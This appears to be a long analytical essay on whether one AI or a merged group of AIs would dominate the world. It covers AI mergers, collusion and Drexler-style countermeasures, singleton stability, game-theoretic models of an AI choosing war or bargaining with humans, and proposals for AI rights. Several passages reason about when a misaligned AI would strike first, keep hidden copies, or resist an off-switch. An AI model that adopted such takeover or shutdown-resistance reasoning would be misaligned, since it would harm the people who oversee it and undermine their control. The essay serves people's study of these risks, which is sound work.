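Greater intelligence may not settle disputes between AI systems. Torges (2021) warns in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that bargaining between AI systems could fail catastrophically even if each were aligned, and that people cannot safely leave the problem for the AIs to solve.

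Disagreements about the facts further complicate a merger. Each AI will want the successor to use that AI's forecasts when judging how well a plan serves that AI's goal. A successor that does this will, in effect, multiply each AI's weight by the probability that AI gave to what actually happened. If two AIs start with equal weights, and an event occurs that one thought 80 percent likely and the other 20 percent, their weights become 80 and 20 percent. After a second event like this, they are 94 and 6 percent. A merger between equals could therefore end with the successor pursuing one side's goal almost exclusively, under terms both had accepted.

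### Reading each other's goals

The formula assumes that each AI has a utility function that another AI can find and read. Jonathan Paulson questions this in *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023), because AIs increasingly look unlikely to have explicit utility functions. He thinks suggesting that AIs merge their utility functions is not much better than suggesting that humans do. He compares AIs reading each other's code to people trying to coordinate by looking at each other's MRI scans.

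Dai replied to Paulson that an AI improving itself would probably end up with an explicit representation of its values, because this would protect it from value drift and manipulation and make coordination easier. Even without one, AIs could negotiate and jointly build successors whose values were a compromise. Dai also thought AIs with simple goals would find all this easier, which is bad for humans if human values are complicated.

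This is a reasonable answer about the distant future. It is less convincing about the first superintelligences, which may well be neural networks whose goals are mixed up with everything else they have learned. AIs with readable goals might eventually outcompete them, but only if making goals readable doesn't make the AIs much less capable.

The parties also have to trust the handover. In the usual proposal, they build the successor from scratch while each watches the construction, and then both transfer their resources to it and shut down. They can design the successor so that it carries out the bargain only if both complete the transfer. The two AIs in *AI 2027* do roughly this.

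Checking that a new machine has the right program is easier than checking that the old one is gone. An AI could keep a hidden copy of itself, along with some money or stolen computing power, and return later to renegotiate. The other parties to the merger would have to rule out such copies everywhere in the world. A small hidden copy might not matter if the successor were strong enough to defeat it, so the danger is greatest when a party can hide a substantial part of its power.

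For AIs that modify their own goals instead of building a successor, Dai suggested that a trusted third party could enforce the agreement. He noted that this might stop working when only two groups were left, because nobody could then act as the third party. The process could end with two giant AIs that each contained many former rivals.

McCluskey (2022), in *Cooperation with and between AGIs*, expects AIs to cooperate better with each other than with people, but he is unsure whether doubts about hidden code and data would cripple negotiations. He considers merging quite unlikely while AIs are at roughly human level. Evolution strongly favored people who were good at modeling other people, but developers will probably emphasize this skill less in AIs.

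### If coordination improves gradually

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett accepts that AIs will become good at coordinating, but argues that this ability will grow gradually, so power would concentrate slowly enough for people to notice and pull back. He expects humans to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than people at coordinating. He would leave any later problems caused by near-perfect coordination to our smarter descendants.

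Dai asked how Barnett could know that a solution would still exist by then, since keeping humans in charge might have been necessary. Another critic pointed out that people often notice a danger and fail to act, as they have with climate change.

Dai also disputed Barnett's remark that current AIs can't merge, pointing out that developers routinely combine models by manipulating their internal numbers. Barnett replied that he meant agents that combine their values. He seems to be right about that, because averaging the numbers inside two models doesn't reliably produce an agent that pursues a fair compromise between their values.

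Gradual progress gives people more time to guard against collusion among AI systems. McCluskey describes proposals by the researcher Eric Drexler to make collusion harder. Developers would use several different systems to suggest answers and others to criticize those answers, give each system only the information its task required, and prevent it from remembering earlier tasks. McCluskey doesn't think these measures are too burdensome, but he doubts that a typical software developer would adopt them unless concern about collusion became widespread.

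Barnett's objection is mainly about when AIs would merge. It gives a reason to doubt an early, sudden merger, but AIs could still merge later as their ability to coordinate slowly improved. The delay might also be short if AIs were improving each other quickly.

### Whether copies would stay together

AIs that were already copies of one system might not need to negotiate a merger. Barnett objects to treating them as one agent because competing projects will train different systems, and even copies of one system may receive different further training for different jobs. Barnett adds that identical copies might have goals that refer to themselves. Ten copies that all want more paperclips share a goal, but they would conflict if each wanted to keep itself running and there was room for only nine.

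Paulson is skeptical for a similar reason. A commenter asked him to imagine billions of digital copies of the mathematician John von Neumann doing various jobs around the world and deciding that they should be in charge. Paulson didn't think the copies would decide anything as a group, because cooperating isn't trivial even with a near-copy of yourself. He expected most of them to end up working for the people who had created them or worked with them most closely.

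The strongest reply is economic. Dai's *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argues that companies stop growing partly because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. Many of these costs, such as shirking, office politics, monitoring, and proving that one is trustworthy, arise because people want different things. A company staffed by AIs that all shared their chief executive's aims could avoid nearly all of these and so grow much larger. Dai thought some countries might put their whole economy under copies of one AI to outcompete the others.

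Copies of an AI could act as one without utility functions or mergers, but they would have to keep the same aims. That is easier to imagine for programs that a company regularly resets than for agents that learn for years in different jobs. *Your left brain doesn't trade with your right* suggests that AIs could pass on new skills by copying the relevant internal numbers, as easily as copying a file. A commenter on the piece wondered whether that would still work once AIs learned continually. After enough separate learning, the numbers that encode a skill in one copy may be of little use in another. Frequent synchronization could prevent this, but it would erase some of the useful differences between specialists.

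Copies of one system seem more likely to act together than rival systems do, at least at first. The argument that many systems would act as one therefore fits best in a world where one model already does most of the AI work. If five companies each had a million copies of their own model, the result might be five fairly united groups.

### What a shared decision theory would add

Some people expect superintelligences to cooperate because they would all adopt a similar decision theory, or method of choosing. In logical decision theory, an agent chooses as if it were also choosing for every agent that reasons the same way. Suppose two AIs face the prisoner's dilemma, the standard test, and get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. Each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But an AI facing an exact copy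 of itself knows they will both make the same choice, so it gets 3 points by cooperating and only 1 by cheating.

The reasoning weakens as the AIs become less alike. In a simple version, q is the chance that the other AI makes the same choice. Cooperating is worth 3q on average and cheating is worth q + 5(1 − q), so cooperating is better only if q is above 5/7, or about 71 percent. Near-copies might easily exceed that threshold, but two rival systems might not.

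Barnett objects that this misunderstands what makes coordination hard. Agents have to communicate and synchronize their work without too much waste, and no decision theory does that for them. Hanson similarly told Dai that agents with perfectly matched values can still coordinate poorly. The prisoner's dilemma involves two possible actions and payoffs that everyone knows, whereas an economy requires millions of decisions about who should do what, based on information scattered among the participants.

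AIs should nevertheless be able to communicate much better than people. McCluskey expects them to exchange internal representations of concepts directly, whereas people have to reduce a messy idea to a few words. They might also standardize negotiations. For example, a writer who now gives up on using a copyrighted picture because asking permission takes too long could get a price within seconds.

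However, the copies also have to process the information they receive. If 300,000 copies of an AI each read everything the others produced, each would have to read about 300,000 times as much as it wrote. *What fully automated firms will look like* predicts that a company of AIs will seem like "a unified intelligence" from the outside, with every piece of knowledge from millions of copies given due consideration. But the copies would presumably have to summarize and specialize, so each would act on different, incomplete information. They might still work together far better than any human organization. Barnett is right that a shared decision theory doesn't eliminate the problem, but he hasn't shown that the remaining difficulties would stop AIs from acting as one.

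### Why a merger is not a victory for one AI

If several AIs merged, the result would probably be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, since one agent would make the final decisions. But none of the original AIs would have taken control from the others. Suppose a leader has 40 percent of the world's power and four rivals have 15 percent each. If all five merge and divide resources in proportion to their power, most of the resources go to goals the leader doesn't share, whereas if the leader took over, it could use all of them for its own goals.

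This matters for people because one of the parties might represent them. In AI Futures' second scenario, an aligned AI gets a quarter of the universe beyond Earth by bargaining with two misaligned ones. McCluskey thinks people may have enough negotiating power to get some of their values into a shared utility function, but he is "quite nervous" because this is hard to analyze.

McCluskey also considers a world with a huge number of AIs that each have slightly mistaken versions of human values. If the mistakes were independent, a merger would average them out. With 100 equally weighted AIs, the typical error would be a tenth of that of a single AI. But if the correlation between any two AIs' mistakes were 0.5, the error would still be about 71 percent as large, and adding more AIs would barely reduce it. He thinks it wildly optimistic to expect mostly uncorrelated mistakes. Companies that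 train similar models in similar ways will probably make some of the same mistakes.

If the merged AI simply maximizes the weighted sum, a party whose goal has a low weight may get nothing, as in the case of staples. Whether every party's goals survive in practice therefore depends on the terms of the agreement, and a weak party would have good reason to insist on a fixed share.

People also describe AIs as acting "as one" in a looser sense. *Autarkic Agency Will Likely Migrate Upwards* (Millidge 2026) argues that it makes little difference whether one company takes over the entire economy or countless companies deal with each other at almost no cost, and that both would be a single economic organism. This view has some mathematical support. Under standard assumptions, if nobody in an economy can gain without someone else losing, a single planner would choose the same outcome by maximizing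 some weighted sum of everyone's utility.

But this makes unity so easy to achieve that it shows little about who has power. An efficient market with a thousand owners can also fit the formula, though it is not a dictatorship. When interests change, an independent AI can withdraw from an arrangement, demand better terms or cheat, while an AI that has given everything to a successor and shut down can do none of these things. Only the second case is the kind of merger that the argument for a singleton requires.

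### Whether a very large AI would stay united

A single AI that governed the world, however it came to power, would have to delegate. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that delegation would eventually destroy it. The essay says that minds and governments are only ever partly unified, and mostly while acting against outside resistance. Military branches, intelligence agencies and profitable industries have conflicting practical interests even when they agree about ultimate values. With no outside enemy to make them cooperate, the parts of the AI's government would compete for independence and sometimes go to war.

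If this is right, then as a singleton grew it would lose its greatest advantage over human conspirators, which is that it doesn't have to fear betrayal by its partners. But the evidence comes from people and human institutions. An army and a navy compete partly because their officers want promotions, money and prestige. AI departments wouldn't necessarily have these motives, though training that rewarded each department for its own success might produce similar ones.

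Millidge gives reasons to expect AIs to overcome limits that have held back human organizations. Companies hire outsiders when doing so costs less than coordinating the work internally. Better communication lowers both costs, so it doesn't automatically favor small, independent units. Modern technology has allowed companies and states to grow much larger. Millidge thinks that AIs with fast enough connections might join into a "super-mind", much as single cells once joined into animals. A liver cell can't survive without the rest of the body, though the body as a whole is largely self-sufficient.

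Cancer weakens the comparison, because cancer cells have nearly the same genes as their neighbors but still stop cooperating with them, and the body spends a lot of effort suppressing them. A super-mind might also need something like an immune system, which would use some of its resources.

Millidge also considers what could stop such a union. AIs might value their independence, but he doubts this would last against competition from those that joined. Another possibility comes from ecology. As one type of organism becomes common, others gain more by exploiting its weaknesses, which can preserve diversity indefinitely. Millidge now leans against this happening among AIs, because a mind with enormous computing power might have no weaknesses worth exploiting, though he admits that this may reflect a lack of imagination.

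A system can have a single goal without controlling every decision centrally. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that favors a world of many cooperating AIs, has argued that a single shared goal would recreate the problems of Soviet planning. McCluskey replies that a unified AI could contain components with competing theories and strategies. Companies that give employees shares bring them closer to a single goal, and if anything need less central planning as a result, because they can trust their employees more. This answers the claim that a unified AI would have to be inefficient, but it doesn't settle whether the components would stay loyal after years of competing with each other.

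### The limits of proof

Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking, without success, for a mathematical design for an agent that would provably keep its goals as it rewrote itself. The Palladium essay also suggests that results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems may show that the search was hopeless.

Suppose an AI accepts only changes that it can prove are safe, and it wants to build a successor that uses the same rules of proof. It would like to prove in advance that whatever the successor proves will be true. But Löb's theorem says that if a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove this statement, then it is true", it can already prove the statement itself. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. In the simplest designs, an AI can fully trust only successors with weaker rules than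 its own.

This is an obstacle to a perfect guarantee, but it is a poor reason to think that goals must change. An AI could accept a successor that was very probably safe, just as engineers trust bridges without a logical proof that they will stand. The theorems also rule out only methods that work for every program, and an AI could choose to build a successor that was unusually easy to check. So nobody can assume a singleton would be perfectly stable, although it might last a very long time.

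### Drift and distance

Small risks add up over time. If each new generation of an AI had a 1 percent chance of changing its goals, the original goals would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. Digital systems can correct some errors, however. Suppose the AI kept three copies of its goals, each with an independent 1 percent chance of corruption, and always followed the majority. The risk per generation would fall to about 0.03 percent, and the chance of surviving 100 generations would rise to 97 percent.

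Keeping copies of its original goals doesn't help an AI if its interpretation of them changes. Palladium gives the example of liberty, which Americans understood fairly clearly in the eighteenth century but which became ambiguous as the society built on it changed. An AI that transformed the world would keep meeting situations its original goals didn't cover. Two of its departments might interpret the same goals differently, even if both had perfect copies. A goal such as making paperclips would be less vulnerable to this than a goal such as protecting human freedom, so the most durable singleton might not be the most desirable one.

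Distance would make disagreements harder to settle, but it is hardly an obstacle to one AI governing the Earth, because a signal can reach the other side of the planet in about a tenth of a second. Millidge estimates that a mind able to wait minutes or hours for its parts to coordinate could extend one to ten times as far from its center as the Earth is from the sun. A signal would take nearly three hours to cross the largest such mind.

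The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so the answer to a question sent there would take over eight years to arrive. To an AI that thought fifty times as fast as a person, the wait would feel like more than 400 years. Millidge expects that probes sent to distant galaxies would have to solve problems for themselves, and that the super-minds in different solar systems would probably be fully autonomous.

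Those colonies might keep the same goals and never conflict. But the original AI could not supervise them or respond in time if they changed, so it might no longer count as a singleton by Bostrom's definition. An AI that cared about permanent control might therefore refuse to build probes capable of independent thought, even if that left most of the universe unused.

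## Whether an AI able to dominate would choose conflict over bargaining

An AI that could take over the world might still decide not to. A takeover would have drawbacks and risks, and depending on its goals, the AI might be able to get most of what it wanted in other ways.

The usual argument for the premise is that power helps with almost any goal. An AI trying to make paperclips or cure diseases could do more with more computers, energy and money, and could not continue if someone switched it off or changed its goals. Omohundro and Bostrom concluded that AIs with very different final goals would seek many of the same things along the way, an idea they call instrumental convergence. Goldstein points out in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that an AI that sought more power, autonomy and resources would come into conflict with people.

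An AI might want power because it could use it to achieve more of its goals, but that doesn't explain why it would use force to get it. Similarly, most people could do more of what they care about with a million dollars, but very few rob banks to get it.

### Barnett's case for trade

Barnett doubts that an AI able to take over would find it worthwhile. Instead of trying to seize everyone's property, it could trade, compromise and become very rich within a system of laws. War uses up resources that could have produced something else, and an attacker that isn't certain to win may lose everything. Barnett also thinks an AI powerful enough to defeat people easily would gain little by doing so, because they would hardly threaten it. Partly for these reasons, he put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years at about 10 percent.

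One critic replied that people would remain an indirect threat as long as they could build new AIs with different goals. This gives an AI a reason to control what people build, though it might be able to do that without taking everything they own.

### The bargaining model of war

The standard analysis of this choice in political science is that war destroys things, so both sides would do better to agree in advance to the division they expect the war to produce, instead of fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks what prevents such agreements.

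Suppose an AI and a weaker opponent, which could be humanity, a government or another AI, are in dispute over a prize worth 1. The AI would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War would cost the AI a and its opponent b, both measured as fractions of the prize. Fighting is then worth p − a to the AI and 1 − p − b to its opponent. If x is the share that the AI gets in a settlement, both sides prefer the settlement to war whenever

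p − a < x < p + b

If the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning and each side would lose 5 percent of the prize by fighting, war is worth 85 percent of the prize to the AI and 5 percent to its opponent. Any division that gives the AI between 85 and 95 percent is better for both, because they are in effect sharing the 10 percent that a war would have destroyed.

The bargaining range is wider if the parties dislike risk. Suppose the AI's utility is the square root of its share and war would consume no resources. A 90 percent chance of everything is then worth as much to it as a guaranteed 81 percent, so it would settle for 81 percent. An AI that valued every unit of resources equally would hold out for 90 percent. Bostrom points out that an AI might lack the diminishing returns that make states cautious. This would make it a harder bargainer, but wouldn't by itself make war the better option.

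The model supports Barnett's claim that even a very strong AI could prefer a deal, but the deal may divide property very differently from how it is divided now. In Goldstein's version, a party prefers war to the status quo whenever it expects to gain more from war than its current share. An AI that owned 10 percent of the world's resources and could expect 85 percent from a war would not settle for keeping its 10 percent. It might accept peace, but only if laws and institutions let its share grow much larger, and quickly enough.

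### Disagreement about who would win

One reason rational opponents might fight, even when a settlement would leave both better off, is that they disagree about their chances of winning. Suppose each side expects fighting to lose it the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize. If the AI believes it has a 90 percent chance of winning, it will demand at least 85 percent of the prize. If its opponent believes its own chance is 50 percent, it will demand at least 45 percent. No division can satisfy both. In general, no settlement is acceptable to both sides when their estimates of their own chances add up to more than 1 + a + b, where a and b are the losses each side expects from fighting, as shares of the prize.

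An AI and a rival that disagree about who would win a conflict could try to settle the question by talking, but each has reasons to exaggerate its strength and hide its plans. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe its claims of strength, and explaining the plan could have ruined it. An AI that had discovered how to disable a rival's computers would face a similar problem, because a demonstration would help the rival repair the flaw.

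Goldstein thinks AIs and people are especially likely to disagree about who would win a war. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test is a poor guide to its chance of winning one. There has never been a war between humans and AIs, so neither side could learn from earlier ones, and AIs might analyze the same evidence very differently. He also expects people to be overconfident. Leaders who regard AI as an obedient tool may not consider bargaining with it, and may in effect put their chance of victory at 100 percent. He recommends better measurements of AI abilities and realistic war games.

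Such disagreements may shrink when one side is overwhelmingly strong. An AI with many ways of winning could reveal one of them and keep the rest secret. War through miscalculation therefore seems most likely when the AI is strong enough to have a good chance of winning but not strong enough to make this obvious.

### Promises that cannot be kept

Even if both sides know exactly how strong they are, they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. This problem is most serious when power is shifting. Suppose an AI has a 30 percent chance of winning a war this year but will have a 90 percent chance from next year onward. Each side again loses 5 percent of the prize if they fight, and this year accounts for a tenth of the value of the whole future. An opponent that attacks now can expect 65 percent of the total. If it waits, the AI can offer it at most everything this year. From next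 year the AI will be strong enough to push the opponent's share down to 5 percent, so waiting is worth at most 14.5 percent of the total.

The AI would like to promise to be more generous later, to avoid being attacked while it is weak. But it will have every reason to break the promise once it is strong. Fearon shows that in this situation the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect its rival ever to attack. He also notes that a rising power may have an incentive to give away or limit some of its new strength to avoid a war. An AI's developers could similarly slow its improvement.

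Goldstein expects AI to bring large shifts in power, because more computing power and data make systems more capable, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. He recommends limiting how quickly AI capabilities grow. A rising AI might foresee an attack by its opponents and strike first. The premise about what an AI would choose can therefore be too narrow, since an AI that would have preferred peace could still end up in a war its opponents started.

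The same reasoning applies to an AI that is ahead but expects others to catch up. One of Barnett's critics argued that people with powerful AI tools might make rapid progress on alignment, so a misaligned AI might expect to lose its advantage and have to use it quickly. This incentive could be strong. If the numbers in the example are reversed, so that the AI has a 90 percent chance of winning this year and a 30 percent chance from next year, it could expect 85 percent from attacking now but at most 32.5 percent from waiting.

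Barnett objected that this assumes the misaligned AIs would act as a group against people and aligned AIs. But a single leader strong enough to win alone wouldn't need such a group. Barnett agreed that a sudden change in power is a real problem, and a better argument for a violent takeover than the others he had been answering. If a lead in self-improvement is as temporary as Ord's analysis suggests, an AI may have the strongest reason to attack while it is able to dominate.

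Another commitment problem comes from the advantage of attacking first. Fearon compares it to two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a duel but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the AI would win 95 percent of the time if it struck first and only 80 percent if its opponent did. If each side would also lose the equivalent of 5 percent of the prize by fighting, the AI would need at least 90 percent of the prize to accept peace, and its opponent would need at least 15 percent. These demands add up to 105 percent, so no division can satisfy both. Repeated dealings often help people cooperate, but they don't help here because the victim of a successful first strike can't retaliate later.

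Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages have often caused wars by themselves. The European powers believed in 1914 that striking first brought great advantages, but they had lived in peace with the same weapons before the crisis. That history is less reassuring about a contest in which one attack could permanently disable every rival, as assumed in the argument for a singleton. The size of the advantage would depend on the same attack and defense times that determine whether a leader can win.

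### Stakes that are hard to divide

Some disputes seem to allow only one winner. Fearon mentions the argument over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which led to the Franco-Prussian War. But he thinks such cases are rarer than they look, because the loser can usually receive money or concessions on something else. The parties can also take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without fighting over them.

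Unlike computing power, energy and land, supreme power is not easy to divide. Two AIs could hold a lottery for it, but the result would be hard to enforce because the loser would have to accept permanent subordination when it might still be able to fight. This is partly another commitment problem. An AI whose goal was to harm its opponent would be even harder to bargain with, because it would count the opponent's losses in a war as a benefit.

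Some of the most important things AIs and people might bargain over are themselves sources of power. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939, partly because its leaders feared he would use them to demand more. Goldstein sees the same difficulty in a dispute over whether people can switch an AI off, or whether the AI may improve itself. An AI that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in all later negotiations, and people who let it improve itself a little will be somewhat weaker too. Dividing the concession into small steps that each side can check might help, but an off-switch is hard to divide.

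If war did begin, it might not lead to total defeat for either side. Goldstein models each side as choosing between limited and total war. Each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one limits it, that side gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side therefore does better by limiting the war only if it thinks its opponent is more than 50 percent likely to do the same.

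Human enemies often rely on clear boundaries to limit fighting, such as coastlines, the difference between soldiers and civilians, and the rule against using nuclear weapons. AIs might have no civilians or cities for an enemy to spare in return, and their data centers might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps in Antarctica, as a clearer boundary. But an AI that depended on computers all over the world might not care much about one territory.

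### Property and contract rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) proposes a legal way to make peace more valuable. It argues that present law makes conflict between people and misaligned AIs likely. An AI is the property of the company that made it, and the company has good reason to replace or reprogram it if its goals differ from the company's. The AI therefore has good reason to resist, and the threat of punishment does little to deter it because it already expects to lose everything.

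They represent this as a prisoner's dilemma, with the AI's payoff first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each does better by attacking whatever the other does, so they both attack and get 1,000 instead of 3,000.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. An AI could then sell medical research in return for computing power, for example. Each deal would be small enough for a court to enforce and would benefit both parties, and a side that destroyed the other would lose all future deals. A treaty in which each side promised not to destroy the other would not prevent conflict, because after a serious violation nobody would be left to sue. A legal right not to be shut down also has limited value, because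 it benefits the AI at people's expense and people would be tempted to withdraw it.

In the table, an AI gets 5,000 by attacking people who leave it alone, so the gains from trade have to raise the value of peace from 3,000 to more than 5,000. Suppose trade raises it to 6,000 for each side and the other payoffs stay the same. Neither side then wants to attack a peaceful partner, but each still wants to attack if it expects an attack. With these payoffs, trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because peace is the better choice only if the other side is more than 50 percent likely to choose it too.

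Rights would also give AIs something to lose, so fines and other penalties could deter them. But this would work only if AIs believed that people would respect their property. One of Barnett's critics imagined AIs that acquired more than 95 percent of the world's capital within a few years but had no vote. Governments would be strongly tempted to tax or confiscate their wealth, and the AIs might want military power to prevent it. Barnett replied that institutions should be flexible enough to give newly powerful groups an alternative to revolt.

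It is less clear what people could offer very capable AIs. Salib and Goldstein rely partly on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose an AI can repair its servers with an hour of computing time that would otherwise earn it $1,000, and a person needs ten hours for the same repair. The AI still gains if it hires the person for less than $100 an hour.

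Comparative advantage shows that trading with people can be better for an AI than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose paying a town's residents to do repairs saves an AI $1 million a year, while the town's land and electricity would be worth $3 million a year to it. Taking them is more profitable unless force costs more than $2 million a year. The AI might also build cheap machines to do the repairs, which could push wages below what people need to live on. Comparative advantage therefore gives people little protection unless the AI has some other reason not to use force.

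### When victory is nearly certain

The proposal and Goldstein's analysis of war both mainly concern AIs whose power is within a wide margin of human level. Salib and Goldstein think human labor could remain valuable to some superintelligent AIs, but they acknowledge that much stronger systems might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them. Goldstein compares the extreme case, where strategic models no longer apply, to people stepping on ant-hills. The argument that one AI would dominate the world usually concerns an AI closer to this extreme, so findings of peace between evenly matched opponents don't automatically apply to it.

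The bargaining model shows what happens as the gap widens:

| AI's chance of winning | Cost of war to each side | Least its opponent would accept | Most the AI would concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 90% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 99% | 1% | 0% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.2% |

In the last row, some settlement is still better for both sides than war, but the weaker side gets almost nothing. The most it can hold out for is what the AI would save by not fighting, and an AI skilled at negotiating might concede less.

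A tiny share could still make people very rich if the total were large enough. Even 0.2 percent of the sun's output would be more than two million times what reaches the Earth now. But the AI would have to keep its word for a very long time. If it later stood to lose even less from a war, it could demand most of the people's remaining share, and they would have no better option than to agree.

A large prize also weakens Barnett's point about waste. One critic observed that an AI that could collect most of the sun's energy might not care if a war on Earth set it back 50 years. Fearon's model treats losses from war as fractions of the prize, so damage that would be intolerable to a country could be trivial to an AI that plans to use the solar system's resources.

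This reply does much less to weaken Barnett's point about risk. A 1 percent chance of losing a war lowers the expected value of the prize by 1 percent, however large the prize is. An AI that cared mainly about the distant future would therefore have good reason to avoid even small risks, either by settling or by waiting until it was more certain to win. Waiting would hardly reassure its opponents, but it would give them time. However, an AI that expected to lose its lead would have strong reason not to wait.

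Trade under law also depends on who enforces the law. Another objection in the discussion was that groups with military power have often taken property from those without it. Barnett expects AIs to inherit much of our legal system and to find compromise more efficient than war. This is plausible if there are many AIs of similar strength, because each would have reason to worry about any AI that began confiscating property, and together they might be able to punish it. A single AI that could defeat all the others would have much less to fear from breaking the law. Barnett's second objection therefore depends heavily on his first, that no AI is likely to become so much stronger than its competitors.

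A settlement would not necessarily prevent one AI from dominating the world. If its rivals accepted 5 percent of what was at stake and gave up their means of challenging it, the AI would have achieved supremacy by threat alone. A settlement leaves power divided only if the weaker parties keep enough strength to inflict serious losses on the AI if it breaks the agreement.

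## What history suggests about concentrated power

The models of attack, growth and bargaining all depend on quantities that nobody has measured. Another approach is to ask how often one party has come to dominate in similar situations. Forecasters call this reference-class forecasting, or taking the outside view. For example, someone planning a kitchen renovation could estimate how long it will take by adding up the time each job should need (the inside view) or by asking how long the neighbors' renovations took (the outside view).

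Hanson applied the method to AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008). He complained that almost everyone writing about the subject imagined in detail how events might unfold and forgot how quickly errors accumulate in such stories. Much of the argument for a single dominant AI is open to this criticism. But the outside view requires similar cases for comparison, and the answer depends heavily on which cases one picks.

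### Wealth, nations and companies

Barnett suggests looking at how wealth is divided among individuals, power among nations, and revenue among companies. All three roughly follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few holders have far more than the rest, but one holder rarely has more than about 80 percent of the total. Barnett therefore starts from a low probability that one AI, or one united group of AIs, could easily take over the world.

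One AI could hold most of the power even if power followed a Pareto distribution. Suppose ten AIs compete, and the second has half as much power as the leader, the third has a third as much, and so on. The leader then has 34 percent of the total. If the second has a quarter as much and the third a ninth, the leader has 65 percent. If they have an eighth and a twenty-seventh, the leader has 84 percent. Barnett's examples suggest that such steep inequality is rare among people, countries and companies. Inequality among them is limited because rich people divide their estates among their heirs, regulators break up monopolies, and large companies become hard to manage. Some of these limits might not apply to an AI.

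Barnett's list also leaves out power within countries. Most national governments control far more than 80 percent of the organized force on their own territory. Judging by that comparison, near-monopolies of power should be common wherever one authority can reach everyone, although no government has yet had that reach over the whole world. Barnett does count revolutions as relevant, which is why he still finds an AI takeover somewhat plausible. But revolutionaries usually seize a monopoly of force that already exists, whereas an AI would have to create a global one.

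### Species and the origin of life

One of Barnett's critics asked why biological species shouldn't count as a reference class. Bostrom attributes humanity's dominant position to our brains having only slightly more faculties than other animals' brains. If a small difference in ability made humans dominant, a large one could presumably do more.

Humans don't look dominant by Barnett's threshold of 80 percent of resources. Bostrom cites an estimate that people use 24 percent of the planet's plant growth. A member of Grace's reading group quoted a figure putting ants at 15 to 25 percent of the total weight of land animals. Humans can decide the fate of most other large animals with about a quarter of the resources, so 80 percent is a poor threshold for dominance.

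The comparison is also weak because humans dominate other species as billions of individuals who trade, compete and fight with each other, not as a single agent. This precedent makes it easier to believe that AIs could collectively take power from people, but it gives little reason to think that one AI would take power from the others.

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared the arrival of self-improving AI to the appearance of the first molecule that could copy itself, which gave rise to everything now alive. He thought no other event was comparable in scale. Hanson agreed that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any others.

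The first self-replicating molecule is probably the clearest case of a single starting point leading to everything that followed. But Yudkowsky said that evolution took over the world, not the molecule, since few copies of it remain. Its descendants have been eating each other for billions of years. An AI with a similar head start would stay in control only if it could keep its successors from diverging, which the first replicator could not do.

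### Farming and industry

Hanson thinks the transitions to farming and industry are better guides. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he estimated how long the human population or its output took to double in each era. The last column of this table assumes that a human generation lasts 25 years.

| Era | Doubling time | Generations per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 10,000 |
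| Farming | About 900 years | 36 |
| Industry | About 15 years | 0.6 |

Economic growth became about 250 times as fast with farming, then another 60 times as fast with industry. Hanson wrote that a similar jump would make the economy double in a week to a month, but applying his multiples to a doubling time of 15 years gives about three weeks to three months.

Hanson thinks early adopters have gained less from each such jump than from the one before, and he offers three explanations. Suppose the first group to adopt a new way of life keeps its advantage for a tenth of a doubling time. That would have given early hunters about 1,000 generations to outbreed everyone else, and early farmers fewer than four. The first industrialists would have had only 18 months.

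Information also spreads more easily than it once did. People can learn to plant crops from their neighbors, whereas a useful gene spreads only if its carriers' descendants replace other people. Finally, Hanson argues that groups that depend on each other gain together. Britain started the Industrial Revolution but, in his view, gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained more on the rest of the world. He expects the next transition to bring only moderate inequality, not an AI in a basement taking over the world.

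The first explanation could work in the opposite direction for AI. Hanson concedes that it depends on the length of a generation. If the economy doubled every month, a tenth of a doubling time would be three days. An AI that could copy itself in an hour would have time for 72 generations in those three days, though it would soon run out of chips. The second explanation depends on whether others can see how the technology works. A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that farming and industrial methods are hard to keep secret, while an AI's code can stay on its owner's server.

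There are also very few cases to learn from. Hanson counts perhaps four such transitions in the history of life, and he admits that the evidence is more speculative the further back it goes. His figures measure how fast the total grew, not how evenly people shared the gains. Farming communities soon made up most of the world's population. Many groups of farmers shared in that success, but it was a disaster for many of the hunters they displaced. If AIs gained the most from the next transition, people could lose control even if no single AI dominated.

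### Britain's share of the world economy

Writing for Forethought, Davidson draws a different lesson from industrialization. He argues that a leader in AI could come to produce most of the world's output, and his argument relies on the eightfold rise in Britain's share.

This figure is hard to reconcile with Hanson's claim that Britain gained little on its neighbors. Western Europe almost certainly produced more than an eighth of the world's output before the Industrial Revolution, so the region's share could not have risen eightfold. Britain must therefore have pulled well ahead of the rest of the region for a time. Hanson is right that Britain couldn't keep the new methods to itself, and several of its neighbors later caught up.

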